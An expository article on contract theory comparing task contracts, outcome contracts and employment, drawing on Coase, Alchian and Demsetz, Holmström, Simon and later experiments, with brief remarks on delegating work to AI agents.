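# Task Contracts, Outcome Contracts and Employment: What Contract Theory Says About Delegating Work to People and AI Agents

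## What is the difference between buying a task, paying for an outcome and hiring an employee?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people and firms arrange work and payment when their interests differ and each knows things the other does not. One of its older questions is whether a firm should buy a defined piece of work, pay for a measured result, or hire an employee and give instructions as the need arises. Firms now face the same choice when they use AI agents, which are software systems that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision.

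Under a task contract, a shop that wants to sell online pays a design studio £20,000 for a finished website, with a list of pages and a test that the checkout works. Under an outcome contract, the shop lets the studio build and run the site as the studio sees fit, and pays it 5 per cent of online sales. Under an employment contract, the shop pays a salary to a web manager, who builds the site in spring, rewrites the product pages in summer and spends December on a warehouse system that wasn't discussed at the interview.

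These arrangements differ in what the studio or the manager promises, what the payment depends on, and who decides how to do the work. These differences are easy to confuse with one another.

| | What the supplier or worker promises | What payment depends on | Who decides how to do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task contract | A piece of work described in advance | Delivery, checked by an agreed test | Mostly the supplier, within the description |
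| Outcome contract | Sometimes a result, sometimes only an attempt at one | The measured result | The supplier |
| Employment contract | To accept direction within limits | Mostly time in the job | The employer, who may leave a good deal to the employee |

An outcome contract may pay for a measured result that is bounded, as when a support firm earns a fee for each complaint it resolves, or for one with no upper limit, as when the payment is a share of sales.

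Each row of the table is a typical bundle, and real arrangements often mix the columns. James (1997), in *A Tale of Two Wages*, complained that economists confuse the institution that governs work (firm or market) with the kind of contract that links worker and firm. Some employees have wide discretion and pay that varies with results, so their terms look much like a market contract. Most temporary workers are closely directed and earn a wage, though they are not formally employees. Researchers testing theories of managerial control had nonetheless used employment status to measure control, even though employees differ in how closely they are directed. James's own model still ties two of the columns together, because the owner chooses the task whenever pay is fixed and the worker chooses it whenever pay varies, which leaves out a salaried researcher who is free to choose their own tasks.

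### The basic vocabulary

Economists call the party that wants the work the principal and the party that does it the agent. The shop is the principal in all three arrangements, and the studio or the web manager is the agent. An agent in this sense may be a person, a firm or an AI system.

A hidden action is a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe. For example, the shop sees its sales figures but not whether the studio spent Tuesday testing the checkout. The principal benefits from careful work, but the agent has to put in the effort, so the agent has a reason to do less than the principal would like. Economists call this incentive problem moral hazard.

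*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates the role of payment with an agent who has three possible actions, which cost him 0, 1 and 2. The free action produces nothing of value. The action that costs 1 is equally likely to produce a result worth 1 or a result worth 7, for an average of 4. The action that costs 2 produces a result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and a result worth 1 otherwise, for an average of 6. The principal sees the result but not the action, and a good result doesn't prove that the agent worked hard.

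If the principal pays a flat fee, the agent keeps it whatever he does, so he takes the free action and the principal has bought nothing. If she instead pays 1 for the result worth 1 and 3 for the result worth 7, the middling action earns the agent 2 on average and leaves him 1 after his costs. The most costly action would leave him only 2/3, so he picks the middling one, and the principal keeps 2 on average. She does best by paying 3 for the top result and nothing for anything else. Both of the costly actions then leave the agent 1/2. The literature usually assumes that an agent who is indifferent between actions picks the one the principal prefers, so he takes the most costly action and she keeps 3.5 on average.

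If the principal could see the action and write it into an enforceable contract, she could pay exactly 2 for the most costly one and keep 4. Because the action is hidden, she keeps half a unit less. A simple commission leaves her with only 3, because she must give the agent at least half of the value produced to induce the most costly action. These figures assume that both sides care only about average money, that the agent never pays the principal, and that the principal knows the costs and probabilities. Dütting and colleagues warn that small errors in those costs and probabilities can upset an optimal contract, which is one reason they are interested in plain percentage commissions.

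A fact is verifiable if one party can prove it to a court or another outsider. The shop and the studio may both know that the new pages are dull, but neither could prove it to a judge, so a contract that docks the fee for dullness is worth little. In James's fixed-wage case, the owner can likewise observe what the worker does, but no third party can verify it. The owner pays a wage and chooses the task.

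An incomplete contract lacks terms for some circumstance that matters. For example, the shop and the studio may agree on every page in March but not on who pays for repairs if the payment provider closes down in June. Better monitoring would not help, because it would show the shop how hard the designers were working but not who should pay for the repairs.

### Where lawyers drew the line

Lawyers distinguished buying a piece of work from hiring labour long before economists studied the difference. In Roman law both fell under *locatio conductio*, a contract of letting and hiring that also covered the lease of land or a horse. Textbooks now divide it into the hire of a thing (*rei*), of services (*operarum*) and of a job of work (*operis*). Zimmermann explains in *The Law of Obligations* that *operae* were services as such, with no particular result in view, whereas an *opus* was a particular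 job to be completed as a whole. His clear example of the first is a gang of labourers in a silver mine, and of the second, a jeweller who engraves a customer's initials on a bracelet. The customer wanted the engraved bracelet and usually did not mind whether the jeweller or an assistant did the engraving. The jeweller normally decided how to do the work and typically had no duty to obey orders about it.

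The names for the three types of hire came later than the Roman rules for them. Torrent (2012), in *The Controversy on the Trichotomy "Res, Operae, Opus"*, credits the threefold scheme to the Dutch jurist Johannes Voet, whose commentary first appeared in 1698. He holds that the Romans treated hire as one contract, but accepts that they developed particular rules for things, services and works. According to Tritremmel (2020), in *Vicarious Liability in Roman locatio conductio?*, most modern scholars keep the division because the Roman jurists put quite different situations under the one heading.

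Under one of those rules, a hired labourer who could not work for a reason that had nothing to do with him generally kept his claim to the wage, so the employer bore the risk. The parties could agree otherwise, and often seem to have done so. A wax tablet from Transylvania preserves a clause that cut a mine worker's pay in proportion if the mine flooded. Rome is a poor guide to employment as an economic institution, however, because slaves did much of the work, both skilled and unskilled, and upper-class Romans thought it unseemly to take a wage for professional services. They objected partly to putting themselves under another person's will, which is close to what an employee agrees to do.

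German courts normally treat a doctor's contract as one for services, because the doctor promises proper treatment and cannot promise a cure. The German Federal Supreme Court took the same view of a dentist who crowns a tooth, but Zimmermann thinks it was wrong. The dentist promises a crown that fits, though not that the toothache will stop. The parties to a contract can choose whether to promise effort, the thing the effort produces or the benefit the client hopes to get from it. The studio building the website can promise hours of design, a working site or a level of sales, but only the working site is both a result and largely within the studio's control. When Zimmermann wrote, the classification also affected how long a client had to sue in Germany, because claims over a defective piece of work could lapse after six months, against thirty years for claims over badly performed services.

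In the United States, the question often arises over tax. Under the general rule in the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) page *Independent contractor defined*, a worker is an independent contractor if the payer has the right to control "only the result of the work". If the payer also has the right to control what the worker does and how, the worker is an employee, even if the payer never uses that right. For example, a shop that leaves its web manager alone for a year is still her employer if it was entitled to step in at any time.

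Officials and courts have to infer that right from evidence. The IRS's *Topic no. 762, Independent contractor vs. employee* groups the relevant facts under behavioural control, financial control and the relationship of the parties. They include the training and instructions the worker receives, who paid for the tools, whether the worker can make a loss, and how permanent the arrangement is. The method of payment is one fact among many, so a seller who lives on commission may still be an employee. Similarly, a South African court in 1979 treated the right of supervision as an important sign of a contract of service but not as the whole test. Lawyers therefore put most weight on who decides how to do the work, shown in the last column of the table, and much less on the method of payment.

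### The puzzle of fixed pay

Firms give a lot of loosely defined work to people whose pay barely depends on their results, even though the arithmetic above implies that a flat fee buys no effort. The standard theory offered one reason, which is risk. If the web manager's income rises and falls with sales, a bad Christmas she did not cause will lower her pay, and a cautious person will want extra pay for bearing that risk. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) judged that models built on this trade-off between risk and incentives had produced only limited results, and that it was still a puzzle why employment contracts so often specify fixed wages and why incentives are so much weaker inside firms than in markets.

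Some employers surely pay fixed wages because they have no good way to measure output. But Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted an account that would hold even where good, objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. One of their examples is a publication that might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage. The example is an illustration rather than a finding, but it is well chosen, because the reporter's words are as easy to count as the freelancer's.

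The puzzle is easy to misstate because "open-ended" can describe two different things. The web manager has standing duties, which are continuing responsibilities whose content she and her employer settle as the work proceeds. They are open-ended because nobody could have listed in January everything the job would require by December. The studio on 5 per cent has an open-ended target. It knows precisely that it wants sales, and another sale is always worth having.

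Suppose a pop-up offer raises sales but irritates regular customers. The shop can tell its manager to take the offer down, and she loses nothing by agreeing. The studio would lose 5 per cent of the sales the offer would have brought in, so it may well refuse unless the contract gives the shop a veto. Now suppose everything works and there is little to do. The manager can report this and ask what else needs attention, while the studio still gains from any further sale it can find, including sales that lose the shop more in returns and goodwill than they bring in.

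An employer who gives people open-ended work usually assigns them duties under direction, and seldom asks them to increase a number without limit. Executives with profit-related pay, franchisees and commission sellers come closer to having an open-ended target, but they generally also have duties and work under rules.

With AI agents, the payment can be completely separate from the target. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or by the token, the small unit of text that such systems read and write. In their survey, Dütting and colleagues consider an AI agent that produces marketing content for a brand, and suggest tying payment to profit or audience engagement to align incentives. But the fee goes to the provider, while the agent's objective is in its instructions. A brand could pay by the token and still instruct the agent to maximise engagement, or pay the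 provider a share of profit and give the agent only a list of duties.

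## Why do firms exist if work can be bought by contract?

In principle, the shop in the last section could employ nobody and buy every product page, stock count and customer reply as a separate job at an agreed price. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why businesses don't run entirely this way. He pointed out that when a workman moves from department Y to department X, he usually goes because his employer has ordered him to, not because wages have risen in X. Economists of the time, by contrast, described an economy in which prices move labour and materials from one use to another.

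### The cost of using the market

Coase argued that firms exist because buying work by contract costs more than the price of the work. The buyer also has to find out the going prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each purchase. Specialists who sell price information can reduce the cost of finding prices but can't eliminate it. An employer replaces the series of contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to obey directions "within certain limits" in return for pay.

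The shop could also save on negotiation by signing a year-long contract with a designer, but, as with its web manager, it can't list the year's jobs in advance. The choice of jobs may matter little to the designer but a great deal to the shop. Coase therefore expected the parties to agree only on the limits of the work and let the buyer settle the details later. He thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

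Coase rejected several rival explanations. If people liked working under a boss, they would accept lower pay to do so, yet most seemed to value being their own master. The division of labour doesn't explain firms either, because prices can coordinate specialists. The economist Frank Knight had argued that confident people take on the risks of business and guarantee a wage to cautious ones, and that few would guarantee a wage without the power to direct the work. Coase replied that customers often guarantee contractors a fixed sum without directing them. In his view, an employer could pay staff mainly out of profits and still be running a firm. His theory is therefore about why firms direct people, and it leaves open why they so often pay them a flat wage.

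Organising work inside a firm can save money, but Coase argued that one giant firm doesn't do everything because the costs of organising rise as a firm grows. He expected the owner of a larger firm to make more mistakes about where to use people, and thought some inputs might become more expensive too. Suppose the shop has six regular jobs, and finding a supplier and agreeing terms costs £200 for each. Managing the first job in-house costs £50 of the owner's time, the second £100, the third £150 and so on, because each extra job stretches her attention further. She brings the first three inside, is indifferent about the fourth, and buys the last two. Coase's general rule is that a firm expands until organising one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or in another firm.

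Critics found this theory hard to test because nobody records the £200 or the £50. An economist can infer that managing a web manager costs less than buying the work if the shop employs one, or that it costs more if the shop uses a studio. Coase gave the telephone as an example in a footnote. It makes it cheaper to run a distant branch but also to deal with a distant supplier, so firms may grow or shrink depending on which cost falls further, and either result fits the theory unless someone measures both costs.

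Some of Coase's predictions are easier to check than others. A sales tax falls on work bought from outside a firm but not on the same work done inside it, so the tax should lead firms to do more work themselves, and tax rates are public. Coase doubted, however, that taxes were the reason firms first arose. Later economists made more of the theory testable by looking for visible features of a transaction, such as specialised equipment, that should make buying from outside more costly.

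### Team production and the monitor

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a narrower explanation in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They started from joint work, such as two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Together the men load more than they could separately, but no one can tell from the weight loaded in a day how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz used the term "metering problem" for the difficulty of measuring contributions and matching rewards to them.

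Each man bears the whole strain of his own effort but shares the output, so each has a reason to slack. Neither has much reason to check on the other, because checking takes time and the one who checks gets only part of the benefit. The team can gain by giving one person the job of watching the others. But this monitor may slack too, and hiring someone to watch him would repeat the problem.

Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to pay the monitor whatever remains after the other members have received their agreed pay. If he catches someone slacking, he keeps the extra output that follows, so he has a reason to keep looking. Economists call someone paid this way the residual claimant. The monitor also needs the power to hire and dismiss members and contract with each of them. Someone with all these rights looks much like the owner of a small firm.

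The blog post *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) questions the last step of the argument by asking why the members couldn't hire the monitor instead of the monitor hiring them. Ten lorry loaders could appoint a supervisor, promise him whatever was left over and authorise him to dismiss any of them. He would have the same reason to watch them as an owner would. The argument therefore gives a good reason for someone to be the residual claimant, but a weaker one for that person to be everyone's employer.

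Oliver Williamson, an economist who developed Coase's approach, objected that the theory covers too little of what firms do. He thought most work inside a firm could be separated into individual contributions, and that truly joint production was mostly limited to small groups, with a symphony orchestra perhaps the largest. Corts (2007) cites a study of American clothing manufacturers by Dunlop and Weil, in which 98 per cent of firms with traditional assembly lines paid individual piece rates and none used group incentives. Among manufacturers that organised work in teams, 80 per cent used group incentives. The metering problem would lead one to expect roughly this pattern, but manufacturers choose their layout and pay scheme together, so the figures don't show that one causes the other. The assembly-line firms can also count what each worker sews, so they must exist for some reason other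 than the metering problem. The same question about why firms exist arises wherever new technology makes individual work easier to measure.

Joint work can also create a problem that monitoring effort would not solve. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses the example of professional cycling, in which teammates ride in support of a chosen leader. Riders' health varies a good deal over a three-week race, and each rider knows things about his own condition that the others don't. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that management had the team support a contender for the overall win who was unwell, on a day when Cavendish was strong. The manager in that case needed to learn who was fit and redirect the others to support him, which is closer to the work Coase gave the employer than to catching people who shirk.

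### Why sharing the output is not enough

Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why a team cannot fully replace a monitor by making every member a part-owner, even if nobody is unusually lazy or dishonest. According to the survey *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), he used "team" loosely to mean any group of people whose productive inputs are related.

In a simple model of a team with n members, each member's effort e adds e to output and costs that member e²/2. At effort e, a little more effort costs the member about e per unit and adds 1 per unit to the team's output, so every member should increase effort until e = 1. Each then produces 1 at a cost of 1/2, leaving a surplus of 1/2 per member.

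Suppose the members share output equally. A member who produces one more unit receives only 1/n of it, so each stops at e = 1/n. The surplus per member falls to 1/n − 1/(2n²), which is (2n − 1)/n² of the best possible surplus.

| Members | Effort by each | Surplus per member | Share of the best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 19% |

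Unequal shares don't solve the problem. If one of two partners takes everything, he supplies full effort and the other supplies none, so the pair reaches only 50 per cent. Holmström's result also covers more complicated rules, such as bonuses for reaching a target, as long as the members always divide the whole output among themselves. The result assumes that members observe only total output and that each cares only about money and the cost of their own effort (Border, 2004, *Moral hazard in teams*).

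Suppose all ten members are making full effort and one eases off slightly, so that output falls by £1. Producing that last £1 of output takes about £1 worth of effort, so he gains by slacking unless his pay falls by at least £1. Nobody can tell who eased off, so everyone's pay has to fall by £1, or £10 in total. But the team has only £1 less to share, so the other £9 would have to go to someone outside the team.

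Holmström's remedy was to bring in an outsider who can take the team's output. Suppose the ten members agree that each will receive 1 if output reaches 10, and that the outsider will take everything if it doesn't. If the other nine make full effort, the tenth can do the same and come out 1/2 ahead, or do less and get nothing. Full effort is now the best choice, and when everyone makes it, the outsider collects nothing. Economists call this outsider a budget breaker, because the members' pay no longer always adds up to what they produce. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's residual claimant, who earns his income by watching people, Holmström's outsider only has to be entitled to the output when the team misses its target. Partners who promised to destroy their output after a shortfall would be tempted to keep it instead, but an outside owner has no reason to hand it back. Holmström saw this as an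 advantage of firms with a separate owner over partnerships.

The same example shows two weaknesses in the contract. If all the others do nothing, one member would have to supply an effort of 10, at a cost of 50, to earn 1, so everyone doing nothing is also stable. The outsider may also prefer that the team fail, because he could secretly pay one member 1 to stay idle, collect the 9 units the others produce, and finish 8 ahead. Eswaran and Kotwal pointed out this temptation in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984).

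Luck causes further trouble because, in most work, bad luck and slacking can produce the same result, so a harsh penalty will sometimes fall on people who worked hard. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a version with one agent in which a target works perfectly despite luck, because output can fall below a certain level only if the agent slacked. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmström's remedy doesn't generally work when members dislike risk, but that risk aversion can sometimes help a team without an outsider. Under his "massacre" contract, the team punishes all but one of its members when output is low and keeps the money inside the team, so members may work hard to avoid a large loss.

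The fall from 75 to 19 per cent suggests that small groups should find it easier to motivate their members. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reached a similar conclusion in a model where the employer sees only joint output, and reported that American survey data were consistent with it. That assumption is crucial. In Rauh's model (2018, *The O-ring theory*), shirking limits the size of a firm only if the employer can't monitor individual effort or output. Large law partnerships survive partly because the partners know more about one another than they could learn from the firm's total income, and because they expect to go on working together.

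An employer who sees only joint results can still decide whose pay should depend on them most. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability*, found that the best contract gives more incentive pay to team members who are productive and to those whose work complements that of other productive members. For example, if the shop's photographer makes everyone else's product pages sell better, she should have a larger stake in total sales than her own output would justify.

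### Is an employer just a customer?

Coase treated an employer's direction of workers as the mark of a firm. Alchian and Demsetz denied that employers have any special authority. They compared telling an employee to type a letter instead of filing a document with telling a grocer to sell you tuna instead of bread. The grocer complies because the price suits him, and a dissatisfied customer can shop elsewhere. They argued that an employee likewise follows an instruction because the terms suit her, and that the employer's only real sanction is to dismiss her or sue. On this view, employer and employee continually renegotiate, and words such as "managing" and "assigning" obscure this.

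American law gives this argument some support. Under the doctrine of employment at will, either side can usually end a job of indefinite length at any time and for almost any reason. Employers cannot dismiss people for their race, sex or union activity, among other exceptions, but otherwise their power to dismiss looks much like a customer's power to shop elsewhere.

Scott Masten argued in 1988 that the law attaches different duties and sanctions to employment than to ordinary commercial contracts. *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents* (James, 2001) builds on his argument. An employee who refuses a reasonable instruction breaches a duty, even if nobody mentioned that instruction when she took the job, whereas a grocer who refuses to stock tuna breaches no duty to the customer. Courts treat the employee's duty as a default term, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise.

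Masten accepted that a firm could reproduce these terms in a contract with an outside supplier, but to do so fully, it would have to restate the whole case law on employment in every contract. A firm that hires an employee gets the standard terms without writing them out. Masten's reply fits well with Coase's theory because it identifies a particular cost of contracting that employment saves. It also narrows the disagreement with Alchian and Demsetz, since it implies that a customer could buy authority from a supplier, though at greater expense.

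The two relationships also differ in who settles a disagreement. James, following Williamson, notes that courts generally refuse to hear disputes between divisions of a firm about prices, quantities or quality, while a shop and an outside studio can take the same disputes to a judge. James infers that employees cannot go to court over such matters either. This can apply only to ordinary business decisions, because he also lists several grounds on which employees can challenge a dismissal.

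An employer's authority has limits. According to James, employees must accept work "reasonably incidental" to their position but not a materially different job. A Minnesota court held that an employer had broken a manager's contract by demoting him to sales clerk. The web manager would probably have to rewrite the product pages when told to, but she could refuse a transfer to the packing line unless the shop offered her new terms. Within those limits, she has agreed to follow instructions before knowing what they will be. Herbert Simon used his 1951 model of employment to analyze when that promise is worth its price.

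## What does an employer get in return for a wage?

An employer who pays a wage gets the right to decide later what the worker will do. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, built a mathematical model of when both sides gain from that arrangement. He compared employment with a sales contract, in which the two sides agree on a specific action and a price before the work starts. The shop's £20,000 contract for a finished website is a sales contract in this sense.

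People who sell goods rarely care what the buyer does with them, but workers care a good deal about what an employer tells them to do. A lease falls somewhere in between because the owner cares what condition the property is returned in, as 鵜野 (2020) notes in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか*, a Japanese review of Simon's paper.

Simon defines an employer's authority over a worker as the worker letting the employer choose what the worker does. Workers normally allow this only for certain actions, which economists call the zone of acceptance. The web manager's zone includes rewriting the product pages but not working on the packing line. Simon took the idea from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote in 1938 of a "zone of indifference" within which people follow orders without questioning them.

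### Paying to choose later

Suppose the shop has two possible jobs for a worker tomorrow. Job A is rewriting product pages and job B is answering complaints. One will be worth £100 to the shop and the other £40, with equal chances either way, and nobody will know which until the morning. The worker wouldn't do job A for less than £30 or job B for less than £35.

If the two sides settle on A today, the work will be worth £70 on average, which leaves a surplus of £40 after the worker's cost. Settling on B would leave £35. But if the shop waits until morning and orders whichever job is worth £100, the surplus is £70 or £65, averaging £67.50. Both sides can share the gain. A sales contract for A at a price of £50 would give each of them £20 on average, while a wage of £65 would leave the shop with £35 and the worker with £32.50 on average.

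More generally, let v(x) be the value of action x to the employer and c(x) its cost to the worker. Under a sales contract, the parties choose the x with the highest expected value of v(x) − c(x). Under an employment contract, they agree on a set of permitted actions, and the employer later picks the one with the highest v(x). He ignores c(x) because the wage is the same whatever he orders. Adding B to a contract that would otherwise specify A changes the surplus only on days when the employer orders B. The change on such a day is (v(B) − v(A)) − (c(B) − c(A)), and the average over all days counts the other days as zero. In the example, he orders B half the time and the surplus rises by £55 each time, so the average gain is £27.50.

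Simon found that employment compares better with a sales contract as the value of either job becomes more uncertain. With little uncertainty, employment can be worse. If the jobs were worth £71 and £69 instead of £100 and £40, the shop would still order B whenever it was the £71 job, gaining £2 but costing the worker an extra £5. The average surplus with employment would be £38.50, less than the £40 from agreeing on A in advance.

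Now suppose the shop could also order job C, an overnight stocktake worth £110 on any day, which costs the worker £90. Once the wage is settled, the shop will always order the stocktake, and the surplus falls to £20. The shop gains £10 compared with the better of the other jobs, while the worker loses £55 or £60. A worker who foresees this will want at least £90 to sign, so both sides do better if the contract rules out the stocktake. In this example, the only reason to limit the shop's authority is the worker's costs, which an AI system that follows instructions may not have.

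The shop could instead promise never to order the stocktake, but Simon saw that once they have agreed on the wage, the worker cannot enforce a promise to consider his interests. The employer gains from keeping it only if good treatment persuades the worker to accept lower pay when they renew the contract. 鵜野 calls ignoring the worker's interests short-run rationality and respecting them long-run rationality, which depends on trust.

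Simon also extended the model to contracts with many terms. The parties should write a term into the contract when their interests clash sharply and there is little uncertainty about what will be best. When there is more uncertainty, they should leave the decision to whichever side would lose more from a poor choice. The shop and its web manager might therefore write her hours into the contract, let the shop decide which pages she rewrites, and let her choose the order.

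Chaserant (2010), in *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, objects that this is not yet a theory of employment. Simon's contract amounts to an ordinary purchase plus a call option, a right to buy something later on terms agreed now. Continental European law defines employment by the worker's subordination to the employer, which Chaserant distinguishes from the employer's chance to postpone a choice. The objection has some force, because the shop could pay an independent designer £65 to keep tomorrow free and choose between A and B in the morning. Simon's model explains why the shop would want that flexibility but not why the designer should be an employee.

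### How often do employers abuse authority?

*Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) tested Simon's trade-off in a laboratory game with students in Zurich. Half the students played employers and half played workers. An employer could offer a fixed contract, which named a task and a wage, or a flexible contract, which named only a wage. Under a flexible contract, the employer chose the task after learning which of two equally likely situations had arisen.

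One task cost the worker nothing and produced a surplus of 160 points in the first situation. Another cost the worker 40 points and produced the same surplus in the second. A third task always brought the employer 30 points more than the better of the other two, but it cost the worker 130, so it was never efficient. The best fixed contract produced an average surplus of 100. Workers who accepted a flexible contract had to do whichever task the employer chose. Those who accepted no contract received 30 points.

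Employers said in 98 per cent of their flexible offers that they would not impose the third task, but this wasn't binding. Bartling and colleagues counted imposing it as abuse. If everyone cared only about money, there should have been no flexible contracts. Workers would have expected the third task and refused any wage below 160, and an employer paying that much would have earned 50 on average, compared with 70 from the best fixed contract.

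The students played 15 rounds in groups of eight employers and eight workers. In one version of the game, everyone received a new identification number each round, so nobody could recognise a former partner. In the other, people kept their numbers and could deal with the same partner again.

| | New identities each round | Same identities throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible contracts in which the employer abused authority | 51% | 21% |
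| Flexible contracts as a share of all contracts | 49% | 82% |
| Employer's average profit: flexible, fixed | 86.3, 58.2 | 81.2, 44.5 |
| Worker's average income: flexible, fixed | 31.6, 41.9 | 59.4, 50.7 |

Even when nobody could recognise them again, employers passed up the extra 30 points about half the time. Workers accepted most flexible contracts at first but refused more of them as they met with abuse, and the share of flexible contracts fell from 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. It didn't fall to zero, apparently because enough employers were fair. A third version tested this explanation by imposing the costly task in 80 per cent of flexible contracts, which then gradually disappeared. But that version had only two groups of players, so the statistical evidence for the difference is fairly weak.

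When people kept their identities, an employer who abused a worker almost always lost him. Only one abused worker accepted another flexible contract from the same employer. The abuser gained 30 points immediately but earned less in later rounds than employers who had behaved well, by more than 30 points on average.

Reputation would not have been enough if everyone had been selfish and had known that everyone else was too. All employers would have abused their workers in the last round, and workers would have expected this. The same reasoning would have applied to each earlier round. But if some employers are fair, a selfish employer can profit by behaving like them until the game is nearly over.

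Abuse occurred in only about 1 per cent of flexible contracts within relationships that lasted five rounds or more. That figure exaggerates the effect of a long relationship, since abuse usually ended the relationship early. The fall from 51 to 21 per cent is better evidence, because the researchers decided which groups could recognise former partners.

In a game this simple, the parties could have prevented abuse by banning the third task or setting a separate wage for each one, but the experiment allowed neither. Bartling and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that real jobs involve too many tasks to price separately, and that a task may be abusive on one day and efficient on another. They give an example in which separate wages fail even with two tasks. In the first situation, task A brings the employer 200 and costs the worker 20, while task B brings in 220 and costs him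 100. In the second situation, these figures are swapped. To deter the employer from ordering B in the first situation, B's wage must be more than 20 higher than A's. But in the second situation A is the costly task, and B's higher wage gives the employer even more reason to order A.

The players also couldn't quit after learning their task, put in less effort or renegotiate. The ban on renegotiation matters most for Simon's theory. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that if people could renegotiate freely and always reach an efficient deal, fixed and flexible contracts would lead to the same task.

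### Why not make a fresh agreement for each task?

The shop and the worker could wait until morning, see whether A or B is worth £100, and agree a price for that job alone. They would get the full £67.50 on average, and the worker could refuse the stocktake. Simon didn't model this option, because he compared employment only with a contract that fixes the job before the facts are known.

*Employee or Contractor?* (Raith, 2023) compares employment with sequential spot contracts, in which the employer and worker make a new agreement for each job. In the model, only the employer knows what a job is worth, and only the worker knows what it costs them to do it. The employer makes a contractor a take-it-or-leave-it offer for each job. An employee instead accepts a wage in return for a promise to be available and follow directions. No court will enforce that promise, so the employer can punish disobedience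 only by dismissing the worker.

Suppose the shop has a single job, worth £75 every day. Out of every ten days, the job costs the worker £20 on five, £40 on four, and £80 on one, when his child is ill. Only he knows which kind of day it is. The shop's most profitable daily offer is £40, which he accepts on nine days. Over the ten days, the shop gains £315. The worker gains £100 after his costs, all of it on the five days when the job costs him £20.

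If he works all ten days as an employee, he produces £750 at a cost to himself of £340, leaving a surplus of £410. This is £5 less than under the daily agreements, because on the worst day the work costs him more than it is worth to the shop. But if the shop can pay a wage only slightly above his average cost of £34 a day, it will keep nearly all of the £410. The shop may therefore prefer employment even though it creates less value. Raith sees this result as some support for Marx's claim that wage labour is exploitative.

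The wage must exceed £34. At £35, the worker loses £45 by coming in on the worst day, so he will do it only if keeping the job is worth at least that much to him. If he expects the job to last another 200 days, the extra £1 a day is worth about £200, which is enough. Raith calls this extra pay an "obedience wage premium". It can be small if the two sides deal with each other often, but if they do so only occasionally, it may be so large that the employer prefers separate agreements.

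The premium also suggests a reply to Alchian and Demsetz's comparison of an employee with a grocer. An employee who breaks his promise to obey may lose a job that is better than his alternatives, even if no court will enforce the promise. On this account, the employer's power depends on the value of the job, although other economists trace it to ownership of the equipment.

Coase and Simon thought employment made it easier to redirect people as needs changed. Raith disagrees, because an independent IT specialist will also work on the database today and the website tomorrow if the client asks. But the contractor can refuse or charge more, while the employee has promised to work at an agreed wage. Raith thinks employees often have several tasks because firms pay a regular wage only to people who always have something to do. A shop with two days of database work and three days of website work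 each week can employ one person to do both. If many people could do a job at short notice, as with Uber drivers, the company can offer a low price and expect somebody to accept, so it has little reason to employ any of them.

Raith also finds less reason than Simon to limit what an employer can order. In *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, he argues that a contract should usually include any task that is sometimes efficient, provided the two sides can bargain after the employer gives an order. If the shop ordered the stocktake, the worker could offer to give up £20 of his pay to avoid it, and the shop should accept because it gains only £10 from the stocktake. But the stocktake is never the best use of the day, so Raith's argument is no reason to include it in the contract.

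Wernerfelt (2013), in *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor*, argues that repeated bargaining is expensive. His model assumes that one negotiation covering many jobs costs less than a separate negotiation for each. He points out that most people would rather bargain once over $300 than 30 times over $10, and cites a laboratory experiment that found the same pattern. Suppose each agreement between the shop and a designer takes £5 worth of their time, while a year-long contract takes £200 worth. If the shop's needs change on each of 240 working days, separate agreements cost £1,200 and employment is cheaper, but if its needs change once a month, separate agreements are cheaper, at £60.

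Buyers can avoid haggling by going to a competitive market each time, but then they pay for a new person to travel and learn the job. Wernerfelt's example is repairs to rented flats. A landlord with one or two flats calls a plumber when a toilet breaks. The owner of a medium-sized building employs a superintendent, who is less skilled than a plumber but can handle a steady flow of small problems. A university has enough work to employ specialists. For a major renovation, all of them would normally hire a contractor and renegotiate when plans change, because changes are fairly rare and each can greatly affect costs.

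Wernerfelt therefore expects more employment where needs change often, while in Raith's model employment can be worthwhile even if needs never change. Wernerfelt's account fits supermarkets well, since managers move staff between the tills and the shelves at short notice. Raith's account better fits the highly specialised jobs of early industry, in which workers did much the same thing every day. Raith objects that Wernerfelt assumes the bargaining costs instead of deriving them, though Wernerfelt suggests they could arise because each side puts effort into finding out what the other knows.

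### Loyalty and identification

Simon's 1951 model does not include morale, and both Bartling and colleagues and Raith deliberately leave out the worker's choice of how hard to work. But an employer also needs workers to do useful things that nobody has ordered. The shop can tell its web manager to take down a pop-up offer only if somebody has noticed that it irritates regular customers, and she is most likely to notice.

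Forty years later, Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, criticised economists who explained organisations only by self-interest, unequal information and transaction costs. He thought such theories were "seriously incomplete" because they ignored authority, coordination and identification. People identify with an organisation when they judge their choices by the effects on it. Naidu, in *What Simon Says*, also emphasises Simon's view that organisations foster loyalty and group identity as well as allocating authority. A manager who identifies with the shop will report the pop-up without being ordered to or offered a bonus, so the shop gets more than obedience for her wage.

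It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour is due to loyalty, because an employee who only wants to keep a good job may also report the problem. Loyalty also doesn't explain why the shop wouldn't pay its manager a share of sales on top of her wage.

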